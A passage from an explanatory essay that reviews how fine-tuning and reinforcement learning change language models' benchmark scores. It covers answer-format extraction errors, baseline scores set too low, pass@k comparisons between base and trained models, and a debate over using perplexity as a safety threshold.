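Extractors can also fail to read an RL-trained model's answers. The one from simple-evals, OpenAI's public evaluation code, gave RL-trained models 0% in 14 of the 25 comparisons outside mathematics in which the fixed extractor could read both models' answers. It looks for a line beginning "Answer:", but Lyu's prompts did not ask for one, and the models boxed their answers. The fixed extractor also failed in a pilot with a Llama 3.1 8B pair. Over 100 questions, it scored the RL-trained model 19 points below the base model, but it had read only 53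 of the RL-trained model's answers, compared with 80 of the base model's. Of the answers it read, 74% of the base model's and 76% of the RL-trained model's were right.

The result did not hold for the one larger pair with enough gains to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with RL by another laboratory. Its format share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. The 32B base model boxed 99% of its answers when asked, and the RL-trained model boxed 15% when not asked, so the two differed little in where they put their answers. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7B and smaller. But this pair also differs from the others in its training recipe, so model size may not be the reason.

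The 82% is not an estimate for published results, because Lyu wrote the prompts himself and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' code does not cover. The figure comes from three base models and one family of RL-trained releases, and Qwen models account for nearly all of the gain. Lyu also excluded models with any fine-tuning on demonstrations, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary chat models. The same error could still affect published work, because 13 of the 17 comparable results in his survey of releases came from answers extracted from generated text.

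### Starting models that scored too low

Testing the starting model under poor conditions can also inflate a reported gain. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. It compared each paper's score for its starting model with the developer's own figure or with the result of a standardised test from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the seven papers had scored the starting model well below these figures, and in quite a few cases even the RL-trained model scored below them. The suspected causes of the low starting scores included answer formats, sampling temperatures, length limits and a lack of worked examples.

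One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when its rewards depended little on whether its answers were correct. The model gained 21.4 points from random rewards, 24.6 from rewards for matching wrong answers and 28.8 from rewards for correct answers. The paper put the model's score before training at about 49%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Relative to the higher score, random rewards added only about 6 points and rewards for correct answers added 13 or 14.

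In a second paper, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example raised its reported MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the essay, Chandak and colleagues objected that the temperature was unsuitable and that the evaluation differed before and after training. Lyu adds that in the single-example study, a reward for format alone produced most of the gain. Much of the 37.6-point rise may therefore have come from the model learning to format its answers.

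These corrections are rough because they compare a base model's score from one test with an RL-trained model's score from another, and a better test might have raised both. Chandak and colleagues relied on published scores instead of rerunning the models, and they asked future papers to release weights and individual outputs. Their comparison shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but not how large the real gains were. It does support the more modest claim that better prompts and settings could have produced some of the improvement without any training.

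Lyu's results on mathematics suggest that this fault is avoidable. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the readable outputs from both kinds of model contained a boxed answer, and scoring with extractors that read only these boxes showed almost no format gain.

### Two models in two formats

Rescoring stored outputs can't reveal how the prompt affected them. For that, researchers test both models in both plain text and the chat template, as *As a Language Model* (2026) did to study how models refer to themselves. Let *B* be the base model's score and *T* the tuned model's. Most published comparisons test each model in its usual format, and that difference has two parts:

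*T*_chat − *B*_plain = (*T*_plain − *B*_plain) + (*T*_chat − *T*_plain).

The difference combines the effect of training when both models get the same prompt and the effect of the template on the tuned model. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' calibration tests, the effect of training was much larger.

The fourth score, *B*_chat, gives a second estimate of the training effect, *T*_chat − *B*_chat. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) ran every model both ways and measured how firmly it held to an answer, in logits (a model's raw scores before they become probabilities). One of its comparisons sets a large base model against a much smaller tuned one:

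| Model | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 8B tuned | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The tuned model was 1.5 logits firmer than the base model in plain text and 3.8 logits firmer in the template. The template raised the tuned model's score by 0.9 and lowered the base model's by 1.4. The models are not a matched pair, but the study found that size adds little firmness to a base model. Three kinds of tuned model were about as firm in plain text as in the template, so the study attributes their extra firmness to the weights.

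When a difference has the same direction in both formats, the template can't be its only cause. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) found that tuned Qwen2.5 models agreed better with a reference ranking than base models did at every size and in both formats, although the margins changed a good deal. Shapira and colleagues found that base models predict human choices better in repeated games, and this difference also had the same direction in both formats.

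A difference that appears only when the template is used is harder to interpret. Training may have taught the tuned model something that the template brings out, or the template may just have disrupted the base model's output. We can't judge the Qwen3-1.7B base model's knowledge from the gibberish it produced, for example. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* suggests that giving the base model worked examples in a matching format would make a cleaner comparison, but the study did not run one.

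A template that includes a system message changes the instructions as well as the layout. The default system message for Qwen2.5-Math-7B contains a request to put the final answer in a box, so even Lyu's plain prompt included that request when he tested the model. The four scores also can't show which stage of training caused a difference or whether another prompt would have removed it.

### Is using the right format part of the ability?

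One objection to all these corrections is that the test should measure whether a model can produce an answer in the requested form. Someone who asks for a data file needs a valid file, and a program that reads the file will fail if it is invalid. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that it is fair to judge what a tuned model writes after the assistant marker by whether it is correct, because the text there in fine-tuning data is always a successful reply. On this view, a researcher who repairs a base model's formatting gives the model credit for formatting it did not produce.

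The objection is strongest when the prompt specifies the format. When Lyu asked for a boxed answer, base models gave one in 45% of their readable outputs and RL-trained models in 70%, which is a real improvement in following an instruction. When the prompt doesn't specify a format, a missing box is an error only because the grader requires one. In both cases, better boxing doesn't show that training on mathematics taught a model more law or biology, although a higher MMLU score would suggest that it did.

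Accuracy and adherence to a format can also improve separately. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gave the Gemma-2-9B base model three worked examples, which raised its accuracy by 20 to 54 points, depending on the source of the questions, and closed much of the gap with the tuned version. But the base model still wrote its reasoning in the required numbered steps at most 22% of the time. The experiment required those steps, so the tuned model was clearly more capable for this purpose, even where the base model could answer correctly.

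It can be hard to tell whether a gain comes from format or from better answers. In another of Lyu's pilots, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, the reported gain was 18.0 points and the fixed gain 12.4, so the format share was only 31%. The base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, against 24% for the RL-trained model. When they did answer, their accuracy was almost the same, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Nearly all of the 12.4 points therefore came from answering more often. Lyu's method counts this as a gain in answers, and a user who wanted an answer would agree, but it is little evidence that the RL-trained model knew more.

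## Experiments that draw abilities out of base models

Tuning may add little to what a model can do if a better prompt or a different grader can close much of the gap between the base model and its tuned version. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with people.

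The hypothesis predicts that a little tuning, or even a good prompt, will turn a base model into a usable assistant. A tuned model that solves problems its base model can't solve would count against it. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with endless attempts any base model would write any correct answer. A useful test therefore compares the two models at a number of attempts that someone could run in practice.

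### A thousand examples, a fixed prompt and three rules

Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65B LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from a public collection of language tasks. Crowdworkers compared the model's replies to 300 new prompts with those of five other assistants. They judged its reply at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, and at least as good as text-davinci-003's on 65%. They also tended to prefer its replies to those of a model the researchers had tuned from the same LLaMA base on 52,000 examples.

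As with the models that imitated ChatGPT, these votes don't measure how much the model can do. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a base model tuned on LIMA's examples with versions tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems or 1,000 multi-step questions. The task-specific versions did much better on their tasks. When GPT-4o judged answers to the mathematics problems, it still preferred the LIMA-style ones, although many of them were wrong. So learning an assistant's style had not brought out all the mathematics that the model could do after equally brief training on mathematics problems. The experiment doesn't establish whether those problems taught the model some mathematics or only drew out what it had already learned.

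Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did without training altogether. Their fixed prompt, URIAL, is 1,011 tokens long and contains a description of a helpful and honest assistant followed by three sample exchanges. The sample answers copy ChatGPT's manner: they restate the question, list some points and end with a summary. GPT-4 marked the replies to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT marked the replies to 200 harmful requests for safety. The average marks were:

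| Model | Base, simple template | Base, URIAL prompt | Tuned by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Much of the gain depended on style. Examples with plain answers and no description of an assistant raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18. The full URIAL prompt also scored higher for factual accuracy than the plain examples, 4.16 against 3.56, though style may have influenced those scores too. Lin and colleagues don't recommend the prompt as a replacement for tuning in every case. Even with the prompt, the base models were well behind OpenAI's models in coding and mathematics.

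The same study also examined where in a reply tuning changes the choice of word. The tuned Llama 2 7B answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers checked how the base model ranked that token given the same preceding text. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank".

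These percentages overstate how similar the two models are in use, because the base model was always continuing the tuned model's text. If agreement at each position were independent, the base model would match the tuned model for 20 tokens in a row less than 1% of the time. A single changed token can also determine whether a calculation is correct.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how little training a base model needs to follow instructions. They tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's replies with the instructions deleted, so the model never saw which request each reply answered. A language model then judged its answers to the requests in AlpacaEval against those of a version tuned with the instructions included. The model tuned only on replies won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The base model won 2.4%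 of the time against the same opponent.

The base model must therefore have learned in pretraining which replies go with which requests. Hewitt and colleagues tested this directly by checking whether models gave a higher probability to an instruction's own reply than to one written for another instruction. The Llama 2 base model did so 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned version (77.4%). The base model probably fails to answer in ordinary use because it gives an even higher probability to text that isn't a reply, such as another question.

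Even after tuning only on poems, the model could write biographies and recipes, and it won 22.9% of its comparisons. Tuning on chess games didn't help, and that model won 2.1%. In the last experiment, the researchers left the base model's weights unchanged and multiplied its token probabilities by those from three handwritten rules. The rules made an ending more likely as the reply grew longer, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. This version won 24.4%. The rules contain no facts and don't depend on the request, so the content of the answers came from the base model.

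Instruction data in Llama 2's pretraining would make these results less surprising, and Hewitt and colleagues could not rule it out. They therefore repeated the main test on an early OLMo 7B model whose developers had not deliberately included such data. The version trained only on replies won 43.7% of its comparisons.

### Why pass@k curves cross

AlpacaEval and similar tests consist mostly of ordinary requests, so they provide little evidence about whether training can make a model solve harder problems. To test this, researchers compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce good solutions it could already find, the base model should find the same solutions with more attempts.

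Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and on RL-trained versions of them. On six mathematics benchmarks, the RL-trained models scored higher with one sample, but the base models caught up and usually passed them with tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples.

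An invented test with three problems shows how this can happen. The numbers are the chances, in percent, of solving each problem within 1, 10 or 100 samples:

| Problem | Base, 1 | RL-trained, 1 | Base, 10 | RL-trained, 10 | Base, 100 | RL-trained, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 95 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 65 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 87 | 0 |
| Average | 21 | 52 | 61 | 67 | 96 | 67 |

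Training made the model far more reliable on problems A and B, which more than doubled its score with one sample. With 100 samples, the base model also solves A and B almost every time, so the difference in scores comes from problem C. The base model overtakes the trained model at the fourteenth sample.

The RL-trained model may still have a small chance of solving C, despite the measured zero. If training had reduced the chance of success from 2% to 0.1%, the model would solve C within 100 samples only about 10% of the time, so in most tests the problem would appear lost. Likewise, a rise from 0.1% to 2% would look like a new ability.

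Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on part of a mathematics collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it on problems they had held back and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
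| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Further training added little to pass@1 and lowered pass@256. The paper's summary that base models consistently overtake RL-trained ones is a little too strong for these data, because on MATH-500, models trained with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms beat the base model at 256 samples by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

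The base models received no worked examples and often produced badly formatted answers. Formatting may therefore explain some of the RL-trained models' lead when each model gets one sample. It matters less when each model gets hundreds of samples, because only one has to be readable.

Two further results suggest that the RL-trained models drew on solutions the base models already had. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version 19, all of them among the 23. The researchers also measured how predictable the RL-trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity:

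PPL = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*y_t* | *x*, *y_1*, …, *y_(t−1)*)),

where *x* is the problem and *y* is a solution of *T* tokens. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The RL-trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own, so they were typical of what it would write. This check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

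By contrast, DeepSeek tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by its much stronger R1 model, and the tuned model scored well above its base model at every number of samples tested. Training can therefore enable a model to solve math problems that its base model can't, and the superficial alignment hypothesis fails if "tuning" includes learning from a stronger model's reasoning.

### Lucky guesses and rare successes

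Final answers in mathematics are often short enough to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The base model then had a valid solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model for four of six.

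Guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the base model's successes, but the readers may have been generous. The paper prints as correct one solution to a problem about 900 residents and the things they own. The base model's method was sound, but it added four numbers and got 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancelled out, so it reached the right answer, 73, partly by luck.

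Correct code is harder to produce by guessing, because a program has to pass a set of tests, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves on coding problems. However, their coding experiments started from models that had already been tuned, so the results that guessing is least likely to explain don't come from true base models.

Another objection is that a rare success isn't a usable ability, because a user without tests or an answer key can't pick out the one correct solution among 50. Yue and colleagues accept this and use pass@k only to find the limits of what a model can solve.

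In long tasks, greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time. It will finish about one attempt in a thousand and has only a 22% chance of finishing at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will finish 60% of attempts. The model can then do a task that was previously impractical, even though training taught it no new step.

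### Tools, transfer and lost problems

Searching for information often involves steps that depend on each other. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up the film, because it doesn't yet know whose nationality to search for. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with a search tool on 200 such questions and simpler ones. They then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt:

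| 100 questions of each kind | Solved only after training | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the curves crossed in the opposite direction from those in Yue and colleagues' study. The RL-trained model scored slightly lower with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) and higher with 64 attempts (81% against 77%).

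Few questions changed. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling the two kinds of search gives 10 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures what reinforcement learning adds to a tuned model.

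Zhai and colleagues call the result an expansion of ability, but they explain it as a shift in probability towards strategies the model already had. The model got better at drawing the right answer from what it found, but didn't learn to use more rounds of searching. Fine-tuning on prepared expert searches for the same 200 training questions did worse. That version could solve three new dependent-search questions but could no longer solve seven others. It also tried about 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 before training. Demonstrations can therefore either widen or narrow the range of questions a model solves, depending on what they contain.

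In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training on 48,000 mathematics problems had different effects on different tasks. In mathematics, accuracy with one sample usually rose, while pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 samples, fell. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen3-14B base model rarely solved, accuracy with one sample rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark.

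To explain this, Cheng and colleagues split a solution into choosing a strategy and carrying it out. The chance of success on a problem *x* is then

*R*(*x*) = Σ π(*z*|*x*) *R*(*x*, *z*),

where the sum covers the strategies *z* that can solve the problem, π(*z*|*x*) is the chance of choosing one and *R*(*x*, *z*) is the chance that it then succeeds. Training on mathematics changes π for other problems as well. If it favours a strategy that a puzzle needs but the base model seldom chose, pass@1024 rises. If it suppresses the only strategies that work, pass@1024 falls. Neither case requires a new strategy.

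The researchers also compared the strategies each model used in 16 solutions to each of 240 questions. The RL-trained model used fewer strategies per question on average (2.66, compared with 3.24 for the base model), but 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming problem, every base solution compared all the pairs directly, while 11 of the RL-trained model's solutions used a faster binary search. These strategies were not necessarily new to the model, because a strategy that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. A second batch of base solutions would also contain some strategies that were missing from the first.

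Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, counted problems gained and lost in mathematics, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and up to 256 samples. They compared standard reinforcement learning with a version that looks for weights where small changes do little harm to the reward. To do this, it regularly moves the weights a short way in the most harmful direction, works out the next update there and applies it to the original weights. The table gives the average over five benchmarks:

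| Solved by | Standard method (%) | Modified method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 57.7 | 61.2 |
| Base model only | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| RL-trained model only | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Neither | 30.6 | 29.7 |

With the standard method, gains and losses nearly balanced. The 0.9-point difference is not much larger than the effect of a single problem in one of the three AIME contests, which moves the average by two thirds of a point. The modified method more than halved the losses but lowered accuracy with one sample by about 0.4 points. At least some of the loss therefore comes from how developers train and isn't an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

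In mathematics that a base model can already solve with many samples, reinforcement learning mainly makes success more frequent and adds few solvable problems on balance. It appears to add some where the base model rarely succeeds, as on BoxNet, and perhaps where one step depends on another, as in the search questions. Learning from a stronger model's reasoning adds solvable problems in mathematics too. All of these gains are relative to a budget of 64 to 1,024 samples, and most fit the view that training makes rare solutions common. They are evidence against the stronger claim that a base model's pass@k, at an affordable number of samples, limits what training can achieve. The experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, and Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer training enabled models to solve a wider range of problems.

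### Perplexity as a yardstick

Developers are debating whether a measurement of base models could help limit AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict text, and proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Each developer would commit not to pass an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied with Anthropic's figures. Kaplan called perplexity an excellent research tool, but objected that as a limit it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Further training doesn't change the perplexity measured after pretraining, so a limit based on that measure alone would not account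 for problems that a model can solve only after further training.
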